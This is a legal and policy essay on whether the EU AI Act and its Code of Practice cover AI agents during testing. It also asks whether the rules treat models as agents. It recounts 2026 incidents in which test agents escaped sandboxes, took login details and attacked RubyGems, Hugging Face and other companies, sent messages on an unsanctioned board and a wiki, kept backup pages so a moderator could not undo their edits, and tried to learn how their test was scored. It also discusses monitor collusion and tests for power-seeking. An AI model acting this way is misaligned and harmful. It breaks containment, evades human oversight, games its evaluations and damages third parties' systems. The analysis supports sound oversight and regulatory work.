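There is a good case for that decision. In the AI Security Institute's test of unwritten reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong student 40 minutes, up from the previous record of six. If the Code had fixed a test in 2025 whose hardest problems took ten minutes, that test could no longer distinguish a model that can only just solve them from one that can solve much harder problems. Companies can also train their models to do well on a published test, and a model may learn to recognise it.

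This is a strong argument against fixing the tests, but a weaker one against fixing the limits. Aviation authorities have long limited catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, while engineers' methods for arguing that an aircraft meets that limit have changed a great deal. The Code could similarly set a common maximum for the share of escape attempts that succeed unnoticed, and let researchers choose the test.

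A defender could reply that aviation authorities derived their figure from a long record of accidents, and nobody has such a record for escaped AI. An unnoticed escape is also less worrying from a sandbox that is easy to escape than from a hard one, so a common percentage would mean little unless the tests were comparable. Any limit set now would be partly arbitrary, but so are the limits that companies choose for themselves, and companies have a commercial interest in choosing limits their next model can meet.

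As a more modest first step than setting a single number, the AI Office could publish a few reference tests each year and ask every signatory to report its results on them alongside its own risk tiers. Signatories have accepted that they must interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The results would let officials see whether one company rates as "moderate" a loss-of-control risk that another would rate "critical".

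## Whether the rules reach a model before it is sold

Reference tests and risk tiers are of little use if a model does damage before the law applies to it. Product duties mostly begin at sale, which is sensible for toys because a doll that never leaves the workshop can't hurt a child. But an AI agent that can reach the internet can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. In 2026, agents from three companies got into other organisations' computers during testing.

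### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

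There are good reasons for these exemptions. A doctoral student who trains a model, finds that it doesn't work and deletes it has put nobody at risk. Companies also need to test models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to escape, and they might test less if testing a model brought the same duties as selling it.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how that limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company whose agent escaped could argue that it never ran such a test, because it meant to keep the agent contained. The Commission could reply that conditions are real once the agent is on somebody else's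 server. The company's argument fits the Act's wording better, though the Commission's fits the purpose of the limit.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Under Article 3(9), a company acting in the course of a commercial activity can place a model on the market without charging for it. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through an app, through an API or on a customer's own computers, and some use inside the company.

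Under Recital 97, a model's internal use is exempt if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if it does not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model that stays in-house, unless its use fails one of those conditions.

A model could fail them rather easily. If an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a company's chatbot, the company may struggle to show that the model isn't essential to the chatbot. An agent that logs in with a stranger's password arguably affects that person's rights. But on this second argument, the Act would cover the model only once it had broken out, so the company would have had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape.

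Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research identifies four ways Article 2(1) could cover internal deployment. That provision applies the Act to providers that place models on the EU market or put systems into service there, to deployers based in the EU, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal deployment unless the deployment is solely for scientific research and development. Using a model to help engineers build a commercial product would hardly meet that condition.

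*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that no customer can use. Andrš considers this coverage especially important for recursive self-improvement, because a company could keep a model in-house and use it to build the next one.

The argument has two weak points. A company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is in the EU, and the largest American laboratories do much of their research in the United States. Pistillo also accepts that tests before internal deployment are arguably exempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so even a court that agreed with him might find the Act did not apply to them.

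The Commission's position is broader. It told Joana Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the systemic-risk duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Two of the Act's provisions support this position. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends.

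The duties could also be read more narrowly, as beginning only when a company places the model on the market, but then requiring it to show that it managed the risks from pre-training onwards. A toymaker must assess a doll before selling it, but has no duty to the authorities for a doll it decides not to sell. If the same is true of AI, a company could train a dangerous model and use it privately for years without ever having to give the AI Office an assessment.

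The Commission was more cautious when MLex asked about testing, replying that internal use, such as the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thought this did not provide enough legal certainty. He has a point, because a company needs to know before a test whether the law applies to it.

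### The incidents of 2026

The first known incident was at RubyGems, a public library where programmers download code for the Ruby language. On 12 May a member of its security team reported a "major malicious attack" and paused new registrations. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) recounts how three researchers published evidence four months later that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Many of the packages involved had "oai" in their names or in their authors' details. Some collected public documents from British government websites indirectly, much as OpenAI's agents did in another incident. The agents also tried to steal API keys, which let one program log into another, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

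In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) puts the number of packages at 2,000 and reports OpenAI's reply that the agents' tasks were benign. If they were, the behaviour is more worrying, because nobody had asked for an attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September.

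The other incident was on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming. It was separate from the attack on RubyGems, though the two are easy to confuse because three of the four researchers who documented the wiki incident also documented that attack. The agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May, twelve days after the RubyGems team raised the alarm, and used it mainly to pass messages to one another.

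According to Willison's timeline, a volunteer moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July. The damage was trivial, but the agents worked around a person who was trying to undo their edits, without any instruction to do so.

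The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July, during a test of hacking ability involving tens of thousands of agents. According to OpenAI, agents got past the controls on their internet access, found login details exposed online, and used some of them to enter Hugging Face and other services. METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

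METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. Early reports had described them as trying to steal the answers, but locking the answers away would not stop an agent from trying to learn the scoring method.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to the research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. By September, outside researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

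Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a similar test. According to Joana Soares, the model guessed login details that it took to be within the test's scope. That looks more like a mistake about the test's limits than an attempt to escape, though the companies' systems were just as exposed.

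None of the victims was a customer using the agents. A rule that protects people from products they buy or encounter on the market would therefore not have covered any of these cases, unless the law treats the tests as putting a model on the market.

### What the AI Office did with its new powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would evaluate the models has 36 people. On 31 July, just after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office.

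Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91) and can test a model or have outsiders test it (Article 92). It can also call on a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93). It normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

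In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Most went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with it, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received one at that point. On 11 September, after the RubyGems report appeared, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

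In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), relying on the Euronews report, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

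In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, it had apparently announced no fine, recall or formal finding that either company had broken the Act.

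These questions are sensible, and asking them may already have changed how the companies run their tests. But a request for information doesn't decide whether the Act covers a test, and a company can answer every question while still denying that it had to.

### Which incidents a company has to report

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

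OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face. It also filed a report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the wiki incident happened in the spring and early summer, and OpenAI's leadership knew of it weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the attack on RubyGems.

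Joana Soares says the AI Act required that missing report. If the Commission agrees, it must believe either that the agents ran on a model already on the market or that the duty covers models still in testing. It has not explained which. Willison points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after two similar incidents, or found it and didn't tell RubyGems. In the first case OpenAI may have had nothing to report, but it would have trouble showing that it had kept track of incidents as Article 55 requires.

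In a 2026 Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the July incident but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

The July incident suggests that whether the rules apply could depend heavily on luck. The attack was on another company's servers, which is at least recognisable as a cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. If Sol was on sale in the EU by then, OpenAI had duties for it whatever the legal status of the other models. But the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. If only that model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 didn't apply.

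The duty can also miss an incident like the one on the wiki, where the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode fits neither of the Code's deadlines cleanly. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, though it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. Yet regulators would learn a lot, ideally before July, from agents that kept backup copies to frustrate a moderator.

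The gap extends beyond Europe. California's SB 53 might not have required a report on Hugging Face either, and China's binding rules on generative AI don't cover models that aren't offered to the public. According to Fortune (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores asked after the wiki report whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this showed that voluntary disclosure was not enough.

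### Whether the existing powers are enough

The Commission believes it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, largely agrees. He told Joana Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He thinks the Office mainly lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

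Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He calls the Act "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing on the market and putting into service. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, considers the Act inadequate for the most advanced models. He told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market.

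Scannell's claim conflicts with Article 93, which mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall. But the article lets the Commission "request" these measures, and if a provider refuses, the Act's sanction is a fine. A large fine can persuade a provider to comply, but it does not itself shut down a model. His further remark that the Office's powers do not go beyond fines is therefore fair.

A more basic problem is that a recall takes a model away from customers, and the research model at the centre of the July incident had none. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Restricting access would have been far more useful in July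 than a recall.

The Commission's best argument may be a practical one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell advanced models in the EU, so the AI Office can question them about those models whatever the status of their prototypes. If a company lets its test agents act freely on the internet, the AI Office also has a reason to doubt the risk framework the company adopted under the Code. The company can't easily ignore those doubts if it wants to keep its European customers.

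This leverage depends on the company having something to lose in Europe. A laboratory that sold nothing there and kept its best model for its own research could ignore the AI Office with few consequences. Lagodinsky argues that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public gets access to it. If he is right, this kind of laboratory most needs oversight, but the law has the least power over it.

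Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, thinks judges should not read the exemption so broadly. He told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good argument about what the legislators would have wanted, but it is less clear that they wrote it into the Act, and companies facing fines are entitled to hold the Commission to the text.

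### Claims after the damage

Other laws may apply where the AI Act does not. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The complaint, as reported, is about how OpenAI built and guarded its agents, so a court may be able to decide the case without considering whether the agents had been sold.

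Much will depend on what was foreseeable. OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged in May could help the state, because the company then had two months to notice it. OpenAI could answer that sending unauthorised messages is very different from attacking another company. That answer would be weaker if the court accepted that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems in May.

European victims may have more trouble under the new Product Liability Directive. Gori notes that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. This defence makes sense for a carmaker whose prototype was stolen. But if a product escapes on its own, Gori asks whether it should be enough for the company to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. If courts accepted the company's statement as enough, companies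 would have little reason to build better sandboxes.

### What would settle the question

A formal decision would force the Commission to take a position on whether the rules cover testing. If it fined OpenAI for not reporting the attack on RubyGems, for example, it would have to explain why the duty applied to those agents. But it may well prefer to impose a fine for an incomplete answer to an information request, which would be easier to defend and would leave the status of testing unresolved.

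Only a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would be authoritative. The most likely route to one is for a company to appeal a fine, because only the Commission enforces these rules and national courts will seldom have a reason to refer the question to the Court. That could take years, and companies would run many tests in the meantime.

Guidance would be much quicker. The Commission could state when it considers a test exempt and what a company must do when an agent leaves its sandbox. Lagodinsky has asked it to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. A company could still challenge the guidance in court, but it could no longer claim not to know the Commission's view.

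Lagodinsky thinks the Act will need updating if the Commission or the courts read the exemption broadly. That could be fairly quick by the standards of EU law, since the Digital Omnibus went from proposal to entry into force in about eight months. A narrow amendment could keep the research exemption but require companies to contain models above the computing threshold during tests and to report any unauthorised access to outside systems, even if the agent caused no measurable harm. Models below the threshold, such as the doctoral student's failed one, would remain fully exempt.

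Such a duty would still rely on companies to notice what their agents do, but outside researchers exposed both the RubyGems and the wiki incidents. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their computing power use and test results. For agents, the most useful thing to check would be the record of connections leaving the test environment.

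## Whether systemic-risk rules treat models as agents

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is something a provider places on the market. Yet the Code of Practice calls for the provider to consider whether the model might seek power, collude with other models or sabotage a training run. This could suggest that EU law treats the most advanced models as agents, even though it describes them as products.

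That conclusion could mean that a model is a legal person, that it has intentions, or that its behaviour creates risks that don't depend on any user's purpose. The Code's wording rules out legal personhood, leaves open whether models have intentions, and plainly supports the claim about behaviour.

### Persons, intentions and behaviour

Every commitment in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* falls on a "Signatory", meaning a company that has signed it, and Article 55 of the AI Act likewise binds providers. The chapter's glossary defines the use of a model as use by "the Signatory or other actors", so the company is an actor and the model is the thing it uses. The AI Act does not provide for AI systems to become legal persons, which can own property, owe duties and be sued. In a 2017 resolution cited in *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), the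 European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons".

It is harder to rule out that the Code attributes intentions to models. A tester can observe the propensities on the Code's list, because they are tendencies in behaviour. The Code's definition of deception also starts from behaviour, but it includes "goals that involve evading oversight" without explaining what it means for a model to have a goal. The word may not mean much, since the Act's definition of an AI system, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, includes "explicit or implicit objectives" and covers spam filters. The Code's terms must also be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a court could apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions.

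The evidence on behaviour is much clearer. The Code describes three of its four compulsory risks as risks from "enabling" something, such as a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon, where the typical danger is a person who uses the model to do harm. The fourth, loss of control, is defined as people no longer being able to direct, modify or shut down the model, with no mention of a user or attacker. Recital 110 of the AI Act similarly distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control".

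The systemic-risk rules treat models as agents in a narrow sense, because the Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. Hazards that don't depend on the user's purpose are familiar in product law, since a faulty pressure cooker can explode whatever the cook intended, but a hazard that may evade its own safeguards is new.

### Quotation marks, lawlessness and insiders

The Code's quotation marks are too inconsistent to show whether the drafters meant the agent words literally. In the list of propensities, the drafters put them around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", and also around "hallucinate", which is clearly figurative. But they left them off "resistance to goal modification" in the same list, and off "power-seeking" in the definition of loss of control. Elsewhere they put "computer use" in quotation marks, apparently just because it is a technical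 term.

"Lawlessness" is more revealing because the Code defines it. A model is lawless if it acts "without reasonable regard to legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons". The words "would be" imply that the model itself has no such duties. The definition uses a human in the same position only for comparison, as does the British rule on traffic infractions by self-driving cars. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison when it describes "lawless" AI agents as capable of actions that would be illegal if humans performed them.

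The standard is harder to apply when the human offence depends on knowledge. A human tester who broke into the wrong company's systems by mistake, as Google's Gemini model apparently did, might not have committed a crime. But a careful tester would have checked which systems were in scope, and an assessor could require the same care of a model under the words "reasonable regard". The definition also covers disregard for the legally protected interests of people affected, so an assessor could call the behaviour lawless without proving that a human would have broken a particular law.

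The strongest agent language is in the Code's security rules, which define "insider threats" as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies itself out of the company. "Hostile" normally implies an intention to do harm, but the definition also includes accidental leaks of a model. Employees and models are alike in that both are already inside the company's defences.

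The prescribed safeguards also differ between staff and models. The company must run background checks on staff with access to unreleased models and periodically test their integrity. It must use sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and it must check training data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage. The safeguards against models are controls on equipment and data, even though the threat from models is listed under the same heading as spies.

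### Rewriting the list without agent words

If the words that describe a model as an agent are only figurative, it should be possible to replace them and still tell a tester what to look for. The table shows an attempt at this for three of the listed propensities, with the office agent as the system under test.

| Term in the Code | Description without the agent word | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
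| "power-seeking" | obtains more access, money or computing power than the task needs | set a task that needs one mailbox, leave an administrator's password in a file, and count how often the agent uses it |
| "colluding" | responds to signals from another model in a way that defeats a check | see whether a monitoring model passes more bad payments when the agent can send it signals |
| resistance to goal modification | keeps working towards the old result, or obstructs the change, after an authorised person changes the task | replace the list of approved suppliers halfway through and see whether the agent still pays the old ones or alters the new list |

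A tester could run all of these without any view on whether the agent has a mind. The rewritten version of "colluding" is also better than the original because it separates coordination from shared blind spots. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of bad payments by an agent built on the same model as the monitor, but only 10% of equally bad payments by an agent built on a different model. Either coordination or shared blind spots could explain the gap. The tester could copy the payment details into a standard form, which would remove most hidden signals. If the gap then disappeared, signalling would be the likelier cause, and the company should restrict what the agent can send to the monitor. If the gap remained, the company would probably need a different monitor.

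But the descriptions still refer to goals, in phrases such as "than the task needs" and "towards the old result". Without those phrases, "power-seeking" becomes a list of actions, such as using a found password or renting a server. An agent that talked an administrator into extending its access would pass a test based on that list. The term "power-seeking" groups actions by what they achieve, which helps when a system can find a method that nobody listed. By contrast, a tester who looks for confident false statements loses nothing by dropping the word "hallucinate".

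So words for mental states are unnecessary, but the idea of behaviour organised around a result is still needed. That idea applies to a thermostat as well as a spy, and people can draw quite different conclusions from it.

### The case that the rules concede agentic risk

*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Pavia, calls the Code's sources of systemic risk "recognisably agentic". Faroldi, who served on a working group for the Code, also notes that the Act bases its high-risk rules on intended purpose but does not require general-purpose models to have one. Legislators thus dropped the central concept of product law for the most capable systems, which suggests that they saw a different kind of danger.

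The Code's testing rules support this view. They require companies to guard against deception by the model itself, whereas in the Volkswagen case the manufacturer's engineers did the deceiving. A provider must also tell the AI Office which principles it intends the model to follow and how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which is somewhat like the guidance an employer gives staff.

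Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues instead that legislators used systemic risk as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and left much of its content to the companies. This explains the breadth of the Code well, since its examples of possible risks range from major accidents to non-human welfare. It explains less well why so many of the entries concern autonomy, evasion and resistance to change. Regulators who were only uncertain about a product, such as a new chemical, would have no reason to list abilities like knowing when it is being tested.

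### The case that the words are shorthand for hazards

Faroldi also makes the best argument for the other side, though he intends it as a criticism of the law. He argues that systemic risk remains "conceptually continuous" with ordinary product risk. The Act's definition still relies on reasonably foreseeable effects, and the provider still has to identify possible harms in advance. Most of the safeguards the Code suggests, such as filtering training data and monitoring outputs, are familiar.

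A defender of product law could accept that description and see no problem with it. The Code's incident rules fit the description well. After a serious incident, the provider must submit a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. Someone investigating a lift accident would ask for much the same information, and neither investigation would need to establish a motive.

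Faroldi's own proposal extends ordinary risk analysis to agents in restricted settings. One version adds up the probabilities that an agent will violate certain constraints. Suppose the office agent must not use passwords that nobody gave it, pay unlisted accounts or delete logs, and testers estimate the chances of these violations at 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05% per task. The sum is 0.35%, or 3.5 expected violations per thousand tasks. A regulator could give the worse violations more weight. An aviation engineer would recognise the method, but the figures would mean little if the agent behaved better in tests than in use.

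Faroldi doubts that this can work for general agents, because nobody can estimate probabilities across everything they might do. He also objects that filters examine single outputs, while an agent's harm may come from a long sequence of harmless-looking steps. That objection is sound, but he makes the Code look more static than it is. Besides filters, the Code requires sandboxes, monitoring after release and a reassessment when a model gains tools that undermine the original assessment.

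For general agents, Faroldi wants regulators to develop norms addressed to the agent itself, much as the law addresses people. He draws on the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents that obey the law. This depends on agents that can recognise a legal rule as a reason for acting, and Faroldi writes that they will meet this condition "by construction if properly designed". But developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. Until they can, a rule addressed to the agent needs a backup rule addressed to its provider.

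### The case that the law needs only as-if agency

It may be possible to use the agent words in earnest without deciding what a model really is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett laid the basis for this in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where his main example is a chess computer. One can predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or by assuming that it will work as designed and follow its program (the design stance). But even the designers of the best chess computers of the time could no longer use the design stance to predict their moves in practice. An opponent does better with the "intentional stance", treating the machine as a rational player that wants to win and working out what its best move would be.

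Dennett considered the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person could, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Similarly, engineers at an AI company who build a monitor benefit from asking what an agent could gain by evading it, while those who retrain the model need to know which training rewards produced its behaviour.

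METR took the intentional stance when it looked for the motive behind the attack on Hugging Face. A company's choice of safeguard can depend on the motive it assumes was behind an attack.

The weakness of the intentional stance is that it is easy to apply to almost anything. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett applies it to a thermostat that "believes" the room is warm enough, and quotes an electrician who said that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Describing a system's goals in a regulation is useful only if it helps people predict something they would otherwise miss. Dennett also argues that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs, but a regulator can use the stance without accepting that conclusion.

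In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make the legal version of the argument. They start from the problem that many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. If AI has none, a company might escape liability by having AI do what an employee used to do.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both already common in law. Courts can ascribe an intention to an AI program, for instance by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or courts can ignore intention and apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, to the people who design and use the program. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind because a stricter rule could deter people from lawful speech or action. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to software,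 which has no liberty to protect.

Their position is closer to product law than the title suggests. They compare a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person to a defectively designed product, and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. They insist that the humans behind the technology are "the real parties in interest". Their worked examples, defamation and copyright infringement, are harms that a court can usually remedy with money. The argument shows how to hold a company responsible for an agent without intentions, but it offers little help if nobody can stop the agent.

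### Lions, dogs and companies

The law has long dealt with things that act by themselves but can't be held responsible for what they do. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a lion, is generally liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper took every care. For a dog, this strict liability usually depends on whether the keeper knew about the trait that made the damage likely. American courts similarly ask whether the keeper knew of a dog's "vicious propensities", a term close to the Code's vocabulary.

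These rules treat the animal's behaviour as a source of risk without making the animal a legal person. The keeper can't avoid liability by arguing that the lion acted on its own initiative. The keeper also remains responsible after the animal escapes, because under the 1971 act a person remains the keeper until someone else takes over. A company whose AI agent escapes may find it easier to avoid liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if courts accept that the product left the company's control against the company's will.

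Britain also requires a licence to keep many dangerous wild animals. The owner must house the animal securely and have liability insurance, whether or not the animal is for sale. A similar rule for AI would cover an unreleased model in a laboratory, which product law may not.

The comparison between AI developers and zookeepers has limits. A zookeeper knows roughly how lions behave, but a new model may behave differently from earlier ones. Unlike lions, models may also be able to copy themselves or read about the design of their safeguards. But a developer shapes a model's tendencies through training far more than a keeper shapes a lion's, which is a reason to expect more of the developer.

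Corporations are the usual precedent for attributing intentions to something without a mind. Gervais and Nay explain that courts convict companies by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company, or by combining what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems as agents without legal personality and attribute their conduct to human principals under existing law.

Unlike an AI agent, a company has people who run it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who traces non-human legal persons from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this, acting in practice without legal status and sometimes with no identifiable human responsible. Giving an agent legal personality would not supply the missing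 officeholder. The Code comes closer, because it requires a signatory to assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular people, including members of its management.

The Code is therefore more like animal law than company law. It treats what the model does as a danger in itself and places the duties on the provider. But it does not impose the strict liability that animal keepers face. A provider that follows the Code and still loses control of its model can argue that it took appropriate measures.

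### What the choice would change

The shorthand view favours tests that count specified failures, for example by summing constraint violations. Someone who thinks the rules concede agentic risk would put more resources into open-ended tests, in which the tester blocks one route to a result and watches whether the model finds another. The as-if view supports describing a model as having goals when designing tests, then scoring the tests by counting behaviours. This is the most sensible approach, because the description helps testers decide where to look and outsiders can check the counts.

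Taking AI agency too literally could help companies avoid liability. In negligence law, another person's deliberate act can sometimes break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A company might argue by analogy that its AI agent broke that chain by choosing to break into a supplier's computers. Ayres and Balkin would reject this argument because they think nobody should owe a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, and animal law also supports rejecting it.

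The more likely defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. The Code's list could help a victim, however its wording is interpreted. A company that has promised to assess whether its models evade oversight or copy themselves can hardly claim later that it never thought of the possibility. It could still argue that it assessed the risk properly and found it low.

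The choice also affects how much attention regulators give to loss of control. If the rules describe models as agents only as shorthand, work on loss of control should be funded according to expected harm, like work on other hazards. If a model can adapt to its safeguards, past failure rates are a poor guide to expected harm, which is a reason to invest in containment before those rates look alarming. Neither view justifies putting loss of control ahead of every other risk, since a terrorist who uses a model can adapt to safeguards too.

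### Evidence that could decide between the readings

Gervais and Nay tested whether an AI agent would stick to a goal. They told it to build a small web server with a login system, then introduced faults such as missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault occurred together than when the faults were mild, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and tried a new one.

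This is decent evidence that agents pursue results flexibly, since a program that repeated a fixed series of steps would have failed. But the researchers had assigned the goal, and customers pay for agents that finish their tasks despite obstacles. The experiment can't show whether agents pursue goals that nobody gave them.

A more informative experiment would start with behaviour that nobody requested, such as an agent acquiring extra permissions. Researchers would block the method it used and see whether it finds another way. If it stopped, the behaviour was probably a habit tied to one situation, and a list of hazards would describe it well enough. If it kept finding new routes to the same permissions, describing it in terms of goals would be more useful. The agents that renamed their backup pages to frustrate a wiki moderator look like the second case, but one episode isn't enough to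 tell how general the pattern is.

Researchers could also test which description better predicts a model's behaviour. One team would forecast what the model does in unfamiliar settings from its past failure rates, and another from a hypothesis about its goals. The goal-based forecasts would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. In the coin experiment, assuming that the agent's goal was the coin would have led to the wrong prediction, whereas guessing that it was heading for a location would have led to the right one. If goal-based forecasts were consistently better, that would justify the rules' use of agent vocabulary.

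What the law means depends on how the AI Office applies the Code, so none of these experiments would settle it. If the Office accepts risk tiers for loss of control that ignore propensities, the words that describe models as agents will have little effect on which models companies release. Those words will have practical consequences if the Office asks companies to measure a model's tendency to evade oversight and explain how it affects their decision to release the model, though the company will still be responsible for those consequences.
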